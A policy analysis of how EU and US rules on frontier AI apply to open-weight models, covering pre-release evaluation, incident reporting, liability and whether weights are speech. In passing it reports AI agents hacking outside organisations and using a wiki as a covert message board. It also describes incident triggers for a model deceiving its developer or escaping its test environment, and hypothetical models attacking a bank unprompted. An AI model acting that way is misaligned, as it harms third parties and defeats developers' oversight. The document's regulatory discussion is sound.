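Evaluation is the duty that suits open weights best, because most of the work comes before release. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) says that signatories must send the AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before placing the model on the market. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the assessment must allow for the possibility that people get around the safeguards. With public weights, someone almost certainly will, so a serious assessment has to include a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, as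 OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss did.

The deadline for the report could cause a problem when a developer hosts a model first and publishes the weights later. A model is placed on the market when customers in the EU first get access to it, in whatever form. If Mistral Large 4 has systemic risk, for example, its report was due before the hosted preview on October 6, although the weights didn't come out until October 29. The guidelines call for more thorough checks before key decisions during a model's life, however. Publishing the weights should count as a key decision, since it is the only one the developer can't reverse.

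Incident reporting depends much more on hosting. ALLAI notes that the Code sets deadlines by type of harm, giving signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer can meet such a deadline only if it learns that its model was involved. OpenAI filed an incident report with the Commission after its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). If the same thing happened with a private copy of an open-weight model, the model's publisher might never find out.

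The security duty ends when the weights are published. Until then, signatories must keep a register of every device that holds the weights, prevent unauthorised copying and limit physical access to data centres, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. These measures are also useful when a developer plans an open release, because a thief could otherwise publish the weights before the developer has finished testing.

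The Code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, also excuses a model from the security duty if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. Every strong open-weight release therefore exempts weaker hosted models from that duty. This is reasonable if a thief could download something better for free. But a stolen model might still be better at one dangerous task than an open model that is stronger overall, so whether the exemption is reasonable depends heavily on how a company compares the two.

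The Code allows monitoring to use sources other than logs, such as user reports and public discussion of how people use a model. A publisher can collect these, but they are a poor substitute for logs because criminals rarely disclose how they use a model.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a company for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model.

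The AI Office first used these powers on August 24, when it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office also asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent humans or AI from stealing their models, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. She did not name the companies.

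The best-known cases concern hosted models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI Office sent requests to both companies after their agents hacked outside organisations. The Office had found that the documents they provided voluntarily were insufficient. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked for more information in November, including the number of incidents and what the companies had changed since.

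These incidents happened during testing, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers them. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before they are put on the market. Under the guidelines, however, a model's life begins with its main training run, and providers should manage systemic risk throughout that life. The question also matters for open weights, because an order from the Commission could keep a dangerous model from spreading only before its weights are released.

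None of the Commission's announced steps concerns a particular open-weight model. The companies it has not named may include publishers of weights, to whom the copyright questions fully apply. But two of Virkkunen's safety questions don't apply well to these publishers, because nobody needs to steal a published model and its developer can't monitor most of its users.

In September, a Commission spokesperson said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Such an order could take a hosted model offline in Europe within hours, much as Lutnick's letter did worldwide, but it could not recover weights that people had already downloaded. The Commission could still impose a fine, and that prospect gives developers a reason to be careful before they publish. The Commission can also evaluate open-weight models more easily, because it can download them without the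 provider's cooperation.

Later amendments have not changed these powers. The AI Omnibus, a package of changes that the EU adopted in 2026, postponed rules for certain high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). It also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, starting December 2. The Act's separate exemption for open-source systems does not cover banned practices, according to Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*.

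Providers have extra time, until August 2027, to comply for models they placed on the market before August 2, 2025. These include DeepSeek R1 and the Llama 3 models. The guidelines do not require providers to retrain such models where that is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden.

### Publishers that have not signed the Code

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Several signatories have published model weights, including Google (Gemma), OpenAI (gpt-oss), Mistral (Large 4) and Amazon (Ergo). But many of the most important publishers of weights are not on the list, including Meta, Nvidia, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot AI.

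A company that hasn't signed the Code must still comply with the law and show in some other way that it does, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's. It can also expect more questions from the AI Office. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) found no public safety framework from DeepSeek, Zhipu or Alibaba. Zhipu has since written one for open-weight models with Concordia AI, and could compare it with the Code.

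A Chinese developer becomes subject to the Act when it makes its weights available for download in the EU. If the model has systemic risk, the developer must also appoint a European representative. It could try to avoid these obligations by clearly excluding the EU from its licence. A European company that then built the model into a product would become the model's provider, and would have to assess it despite not having trained it. The developer would also lose the open-source exemption, because the licence would no longer let everyone use the model.

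A fine could be difficult to collect from a start-up that gives away its weights, because the start-up may have no European revenue or property. Alibaba has business in Europe that it would not want to lose. The Commission's main leverage over such a start-up is the company's wish to sell to European customers later. EU institutions are potential customers. *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that EU agencies are evaluating Chinese models on secure infrastructure, while the US government has ordered its civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products.

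### Criticism from both sides

In 2023, before the Act was finished, Hugging Face, GitHub, EleutherAI and others asked legislators to keep requirements proportionate to what open-source projects can manage. The exemption gave them part of what they wanted. The Commission later raised its proposed threshold for general-purpose models to 10^23 operations, after finding that the models in its examples that fell below that level came from academic groups and nonprofits. A model with about a billion parameters can still exceed that threshold, in which case a small company that publishes it needs a copyright policy and a training summary.

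Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act, PPC Land reported. Some of the Code fits open releases badly, especially its provisions on monitoring and incidents. But refusing to sign doesn't remove the underlying duties in Article 55, and it leaves Meta to work out for itself what they mean for a model like Muse Spark Open. A supplement to the Code for open weights would help more. Under it, publishers could do stricter tests before release in exchange for lighter monitoring duties afterwards.

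Safety advocates think enforcement is too weak. In November, three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, sent EU leaders an open letter, which Uuk summarises. They want the Commission to use all its powers, up to fines and removal from the market. They also object that the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations, and want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. That request is fair, because there is a 30% error margin around the threshold that decides whether Article 55 applies.

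Checking would take more staff than the Commission has. The AI Office's safety unit had about 40 people this autumn, according to a New York Times report summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026). Open weights partly make up for the shortage, because universities and foreign institutes can test a published model and share the results, as CAISI and Japan's AI Safety Institute did with GLM-5.3. But those tests came after the release, when the Commission could no longer prevent it.

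In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the chapter wrote that they had assumed it would apply to between 5 and 15 companies, and warned that a threshold based on computing power might soon select the wrong ones. As training methods improve, developers need fewer operations each year to reach the same ability, while ordinary models get larger and cross the threshold without being dangerous. The Commission can change the threshold or add tests of ability without a new law. A test of hacking ability would be a better guide to models like GLM-5.3, but a developer can't know the result before training, so the Commission would lose the early warning that a count of operations provides.

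## US state laws and the three bills in Congress

The United States has no federal law like the EU's AI Act, so the binding American rules for developers of the most capable models come from three states. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. These laws mainly require large developers to disclose their safety plans and report serious incidents. None requires a developer to ask permission before publishing weights. Three proposals in Congress would create a federal regulator with the power to stop a release.

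### What the states require

In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener expanded his bill SB 53 into a transparency measure on the advice of a working group that Governor Gavin Newsom had convened (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that tech industry lobbying then weakened the bill, which lost safety and liability provisions before Newsom signed it in September.

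Under the final version of SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The developer must also publish a report on each new model by the time it releases the model. SB 53 counts letting others copy and modify a model as deployment, so uploading weights triggers the reporting duty just as opening an API does.

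A developer can publish its report and its weights at the same time, which leaves outsiders no time to object before a release that nobody can reverse. The report needs to include only a summary of the risk assessment, so a developer could still do what Meta did with Muse Spark Open and promise the full evaluation for later.

New York will require frameworks from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

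An annual audit suits a hosted model better than a downloadable one. If a developer publishes weights in February and an auditor finds in November that the developer's tests were too weak, the developer can fix its procedure for the next model but not for the one it has released. The audit would do more good if the developer timed it to end before publishing the weights. Federal officials may also get developers to hire auditors before Illinois does. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026.

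*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS, describes signs of a consensus forming around safety frameworks that developers write and publish. Open-weight developers can follow this approach fairly easily, because most of what a framework describes happens before release.

### Which publishers the laws miss

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. GLM-5.3, which writes exploits nearly as well as Claude Mythos Preview, could well be below that threshold. It has 753 billion parameters, and by the usual rule of thumb, training it on 20 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^25 operations even if it used every parameter for every token. Zhipu's later training would add to that total, so the estimate doesn't prove that the model is below the threshold.

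California also reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Meta, Amazon and Nvidia are far above that. Revenue indicates reasonably well which companies can afford the paperwork, but it poorly reflects how dangerous their models are. The threshold also favours companies that publish weights, because a start-up that gives its model away earns less than one that sells access to an equally capable model, and so can stay below the threshold for longer.

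SB 53 counts a developer's fine-tuning and other later training of an earlier model toward the computing threshold. Otherwise a company could split one long training run in two and keep both parts below the threshold. But a company becomes a frontier developer only if it has used, or intends to use, that much computing itself, so someone who spends a few thousand dollars removing a downloaded model's refusals has no duties under the law. The law also doesn't specify whether the altered copy still counts as the original developer's model if something goes wrong.

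### How a publisher would learn of an incident

California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York gives it 72 hours. Both periods begin only when the developer learns of the incident, and a publisher of weights may not learn of it for months.

Suppose that on March 1 someone sets a private copy of an open-weight model to attack a power company, causing more than $1 billion in damage. Investigators find the model's name in a configuration file on April 20, and a newspaper prints it on May 10. If the model's publisher reads the article that day, its report is due on May 13 in New York and on May 25 in California. The 12-day difference between the deadlines matters much less than the 70 days that passed before the publisher learned its model was involved.

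Some definitions of an incident also stop working once a model's weights are published. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, one of the federal bills, had four triggers for a report, and three of them required no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. One was unauthorized access to a model's weights, which can't happen once everybody is authorized. Another was a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, but a copy on a stranger's computer isn't under those controls. The third was loss of control, which on the article's reading covers any model that breaks out of its test environment. If a university's copy did that, only the university would see it, and the university is not the developer.

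Other people can supply the information a publisher lacks, which deadlines can't do. SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to accept incident reports from the public as well as from developers, so a victim, a cloud company or a university could file one. The law also requires developers to give people a way to contact them. Under the July version of FRONTIER, state attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). That would spread information among officials but would not help a publisher discover an attack. Requiring reports from companies that run open-weight models for customers would help more, because those companies hold the logs.

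### SB 1047 and the shutdown duty

California had already debated copies outside a developer's control in 2024, over an earlier Wiener bill, SB 1047. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to build in the ability to shut such a model down completely before they started training it.

A developer can easily shut down a hosted model but cannot shut down copies of weights that strangers have downloaded. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned in Fortune in August 2024 that people would hesitate to build on a downloaded program if they feared somebody could delete it. By then Wiener had narrowed the shutdown duty to models and derivatives that the developer controlled. The amendment answered that objection, because a publisher could comply by being able to switch off its own copies, but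 it also meant that the duty would not have covered copies controlled by anyone else.

SB 1047 dealt with those copies through a different rule, which publishers had better reason to worry about. A developer had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor the model's derivatives created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If another company fine-tuned the model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, that company became the developer of a new model. Below that level, the original developer's duty still covered the modified model. Removing a model's refusals costs far less than $10 million, so a publisher would have had to consider that risk before releasing the weights.

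This division of responsibility seems fair because a publisher can't foresee the effects of very large modifications, which is also the reason for the EU's one-third test. But nobody knew what a court would accept as reasonable care for a file that anyone could alter, and a publisher would have had to release its model before finding out.

Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly that it selected models by their size and cost, which could give the public a false sense of security if smaller, specialised models proved just as dangerous. GLM-5.3 gives that objection some support. The veto left the dispute over derivatives unresolved. SB 53 avoids that dispute because it imposes neither a shutdown duty nor a general duty of care.

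The shutdown idea returned in Congress in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had been involved in a serious hacking incident. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security order top AI companies to shut down or slow models it considers too dangerous. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that companies would also have to build the technical capacity to carry out such orders. OpenAI could obey an order for its hosted models, but not for other people's copies of gpt-oss. If the shutdown capacity had to reach every copy, the requirement would effectively ban publishing weights, so it is very important whether the phrase "their AI systems" in a bill like this covers copies held by others.

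### What open-source developers won in California

Open-source developers have since persuaded California's legislature to change a law that assumed operating systems are centrally controlled, although the law was about age checks, not AI models. According to Slater, the Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025 required operating system providers to ask for a user's age or birth date during account setup and pass an age range to apps. Apple and Microsoft can do this for iOS and Windows, but many versions of Linux have no central accounts, and some are maintained by volunteers. The law also appeared to make people responsible even if they had only contributed code that ended up in someone else's operating system.

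Legislators responded with a follow-up bill. It clarified that the rules apply to complete consumer apps and operating systems, not to their components. It also excluded anyone who distributes an operating system or app under a licence that lets recipients copy, redistribute and modify it. Colorado adopted a similar approach.

Slater argues that a duty should depend on what a person actually knows and controls, and that the age rules can still apply to companies with the necessary accounts and infrastructure. He doesn't conclude that lawmakers should exempt everything open. He also points out that volunteers needed legal and technical expertise to win these changes, and small projects often lack it.

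His principle is a good argument against making publishers of weights monitor every user. It is a much weaker argument against testing before release, when the developer has the only copy and knows more about the model than anyone else. An exemption based on the licence alone, like the one for operating systems, would be too broad for AI models because it would remove the duties that publishers can perform along with those they can't.

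### Three proposals for a federal regulator

For most of 2026, the main dispute over federal AI legislation was whether it should replace state laws. The Great American AI Act, a draft from June, included a three-year block on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its block on state laws was so sweeping that it would do more harm than good as written.

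The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23. As introduced, it had a narrower block than the draft, covering new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan has since revised it. By December 4, Congress had two other serious proposals, and none of the three would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

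All three proposals, none of which has become law, would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposed it | Rep. Lori Trahan (revised version) | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Form | Bill | Bill | Discussion draft |
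| Check on new models | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Evaluations and approval before release | Government evaluators inside AI companies |
| Power over dangerous models | Block them | Refuse approval or block them | Block them, or limit how fast capabilities grow |

### Whether publishing weights would need approval

MONITOR would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Publishing weights is ordinarily considered a release, so open-weight developers would probably need approval too. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect make the Trump administration's current approach permanent, but requiring approval for every advanced model would reverse that approach for open weights, because the White House framework for voluntary testing exempts American open-weight models.

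The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, an earlier Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025, explicitly counts an open-source release as a deployment. It would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to a Department of Energy testing programme before making them available, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

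Requiring approval before release works better for open weights than most other controls do, because the developer still has the only copy. But if a developer hosts an approved model and later publishes its weights, the law would need to treat publication as a new release that requires its own approval.

FRONTIER relies more on disclosure. Its July version would have required large developers to publish frameworks and the largest to also hire licensed auditors (independent verification organizations). The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would have reported every year on whether the auditors remained independent of the companies that pay them. An open-weight developer could have published its weights without waiting for the government, unless the government acted to stop it.

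The Secretary of Commerce could have issued an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that such orders could also have covered a developer's internal use of a model. This is useful for open weights because it would let officials act before the developer releases them.

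The word "imminent" would make the order hard to use in time, though. Before publication, a developer could argue that the harm is not imminent because it may be months away and may depend on what strangers do with the file. Once somebody is preparing an attack with a downloaded copy, the risk is imminent, but the order comes too late. A better test for this case would be whether publication creates a serious risk that nobody could later reverse.

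According to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), FRONTIER, the July bill, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later substantial modification. If one company publishes a model that took 9 × 10^25 operations and another company modifies it with 2 × 10^25 more, the modified model is above the threshold at 1.1 × 10^26, although neither company did enough training to reach it alone. The summary defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained such a model or begun to, which seems to put the duties on the second company. Restrepo reports that the new regulator would write rules on what counts as a modification, and those rules would settle many such cases.

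### Who pays for what a modified copy does

Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If a company's AI agent broke into a stranger's computer without anyone asking it to, the stranger could seek compensation from the developer. This could help victims of incidents like those OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026.

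How the rule as described applies to downloadable weights depends largely on whose intentions count and who altered the copy. Three hypothetical attacks on a bank illustrate this. In the first, a company runs an unmodified open-weight model as an office assistant, and the model attacks the bank on its own. This is the clearest case of an unintended action, and the developer could have looked for such behaviour before release. In the second, a criminal removes the model's refusals and orders it to attack. The rule may not cover this attack because the criminal intended it, although deliberate misuse is one of the main worries about open weights. In the third, a start-up fine-tunes the model to trade shares, and it starts breaking into the bank's systems for information. Nobody intended the break-in, and either the original training or the start-up's fine-tuning could have caused it.

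Without a special rule, courts would decide such cases under ordinary state law on negligence and defective products. Under the traditional principle in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a seller is strictly liable only if the product reaches the user without substantial change. A publisher could argue that a fine-tuned copy has changed substantially. The victim could answer that the change was foreseeable, since people posted altered versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its release. It is also unclear whether a file of numbers counts as a product, and whether giving it away counts as selling it. Courts have little experience with these questions, so a publisher can't predict with much confidence what it would owe.

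SAFE's liability rule would not forbid open-weight releases in the United States. On the narrowest reading, a publisher would be liable only for what its own unmodified model did without instructions. Many companies could accept that, particularly if they had tested the model as an agent. On the broadest reading, a publisher would be liable for the unintended actions of every derivative, no matter who made it or how long ago the publisher withdrew the original.

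The broad version could well stop American companies from publishing their strongest models. If there is a 1% chance each year that some copy of a model causes $1 billion in damage for which the publisher is liable, the publisher's expected cost is $10 million a year. The developer of a hosted model can end its exposure to new incidents by retiring the model, but a publisher of downloadable weights would remain exposed as long as anyone kept a copy. Meta and Amazon, which have the most to lose and are best able to compensate victims, would probably stop first. A small start-up might keep publishing because it has little money for a victim to claim, and a Chinese developer might do so because a victim could struggle to collect from it.

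Congress could avoid that outcome by dividing liability according to what each party could have discovered. The original developer would be liable for dangers that proper testing before release, including tests of a copy without refusals, would have revealed. A company that added a dangerous ability, or connected the model to systems it shouldn't have access to, would be liable for doing so. SB 1047 made a similar division in its duty of care. Victims would still go uncompensated when an anonymous criminal caused the damage, as they do in many crimes that involve no AI.

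SAFE is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start only after 18 months. That leaves time to clarify whether "unintended actions" include those of a modified copy. Its other powers raise fewer problems specific to open weights. Government evaluators inside a company could examine a model before publication, and the government could require limits on how fast capabilities grow while the developer still controls the training.

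### Publication in exchange for an antitrust safe harbour

A broad liability rule would discourage American companies from publishing weights, but the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, wants the government to give them a reason to publish more. Its paper *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* starts with leading AI companies' wish to share information about theft and distillation. Cooperation between competitors can violate antitrust law, so the companies have asked Congress for a safe harbour, a provision that would protect them from liability for this cooperation.

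The institute would grant the request only if companies using the safe harbour had to publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation. American companies publish weights when it suits them, so a business that builds on one release can't plan for the next. The institute thinks this unpredictability is a main reason developers choose Chinese models. It also expects the requirement to lower prices, because any cloud company can run a published model and competition pushes the price towards the cost of the computing.

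The proposal improves on the state laws by requiring a company to pass an independent evaluation before publication. But its schedule would put pressure on the evaluators, because a company that missed a date could lose its antitrust protection, so both the company and its customers would want the model to pass. A safer version would let a company keep the protection when a model fails, provided the company submitted it honestly and on time.

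The bargain also depends on what "capable" means. A company could meet the schedule with models so old or small that few people would choose them over the next Qwen. If the models were good enough to compete, attackers would want them too. AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, so one possible rule is to publish a model once others of similar ability can already be downloaded. Each release would add little risk beyond that of the models available at the time, but the rule would repeat the problem of many small increases adding up.

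The safe harbour covers antitrust claims and wouldn't protect a publisher if a copy of its model hurt someone. If Congress combined the institute's bargain with a broad version of SAFE's liability rule, it would reward companies for publishing weights but make them liable for any harm the copies caused, so companies would probably give up the safe harbour.

### Are model weights speech?

A law that requires approval before publication must also satisfy the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which means preventing publication instead of punishing it afterwards. The government can require a license to sell a medicine without raising this problem, but it normally can't require one to publish a book. It is not settled whether a file of model weights is more like the medicine or the book.

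The closest precedents concern encryption. In the early 1990s, US export law treated strong encryption software as a munition, and Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, needed a licence to put the source code of his encryption program online. He sued, and a federal district court held in 1996 that source code is speech. A Ninth Circuit appeals panel ruled for him in 1999 by two votes to one, reasoning that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other. The panel objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion over licences, that they had no firm deadline for deciding some applications and that rejected applicants couldn't go to court.

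Bernstein's victory has limited value as precedent because the full Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case, which withdrew the panel's opinion, and the government relaxed its rules before the court decided. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that the government may regulate what code does if it has a good enough reason. A judge had rejected a similar challenge in *Karn v. Department of State* in 1996. The courts gave considerable support to the idea that code can be speech, but they did not rule out requiring a licence for it.

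Weights are harder to defend as speech than Bernstein's program. He wrote source code that other people could read, whereas training produces weights automatically, and nobody can read billions of numbers to learn what the developer thinks. This makes weights more like object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, and the Ninth Circuit panel expressly did not rule on object code. But researchers publish weights so that colleagues can check and extend their work, and developers use judgement in choosing the training data and what the model should refuse. A court might also protect the people who want to receive the model.

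Even if weights are speech, the government could argue that it is restricting their function. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for breaking the copy protection on DVDs was speech, yet upheld an order that stopped a website from posting it, because the order targeted the program's function. A law that blocked a model for its ability to write exploits would have a similar defence, but one that blocked a model for its political answers would not.

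Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any law that licenses them should include First Amendment protections regardless. This is sensible because a court that later decided weights were speech would be less likely to strike down the whole licensing scheme. The protections would also be useful if courts decided weights were not speech, since developers would still need a prompt and reasoned licensing decision.

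The standard list of such protections comes from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a Supreme Court case of 1965 about film censorship, and the Bernstein panel applied it to encryption licences:

1. The censor may hold up publication only for a short, fixed period.
2. A court must be able to review the decision quickly.
3. The censor must go to court to stop the publication, and must prove its case there.

Courts also expect a licensing law to give officials clear standards, so that they can't refuse a licence because they dislike the applicant. The White House framework has a fixed period of up to 30 days, but its threshold is classified and officials have kept the details from the public. That secrecy may be tolerable in a voluntary scheme, but if developers needed a licence, they could hardly show a judge that officials had misapplied a test they weren't allowed to see.

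Senate negotiators, including Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, have discussed a separate bill that would let the government block unsafe models and let the company challenge the decision in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If *Freedman* applied to weights, the third protection would require the government to bring the case itself. Officials would then have to test the model early to have evidence ready before the deadline, and keep records that a judge could examine, perhaps in private.

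A judge would also have to decide what happens to the weights while the case continues. If the court delays a harmless model for three weeks, the developer loses three weeks of sales and publicity, and researchers have to wait. If the court allows publication and later finds that the government was right, it can't recover the copies people have downloaded. This is a strong argument for keeping the weights private during a short review, but it doesn't justify keeping them private indefinitely while officials look for better evidence.
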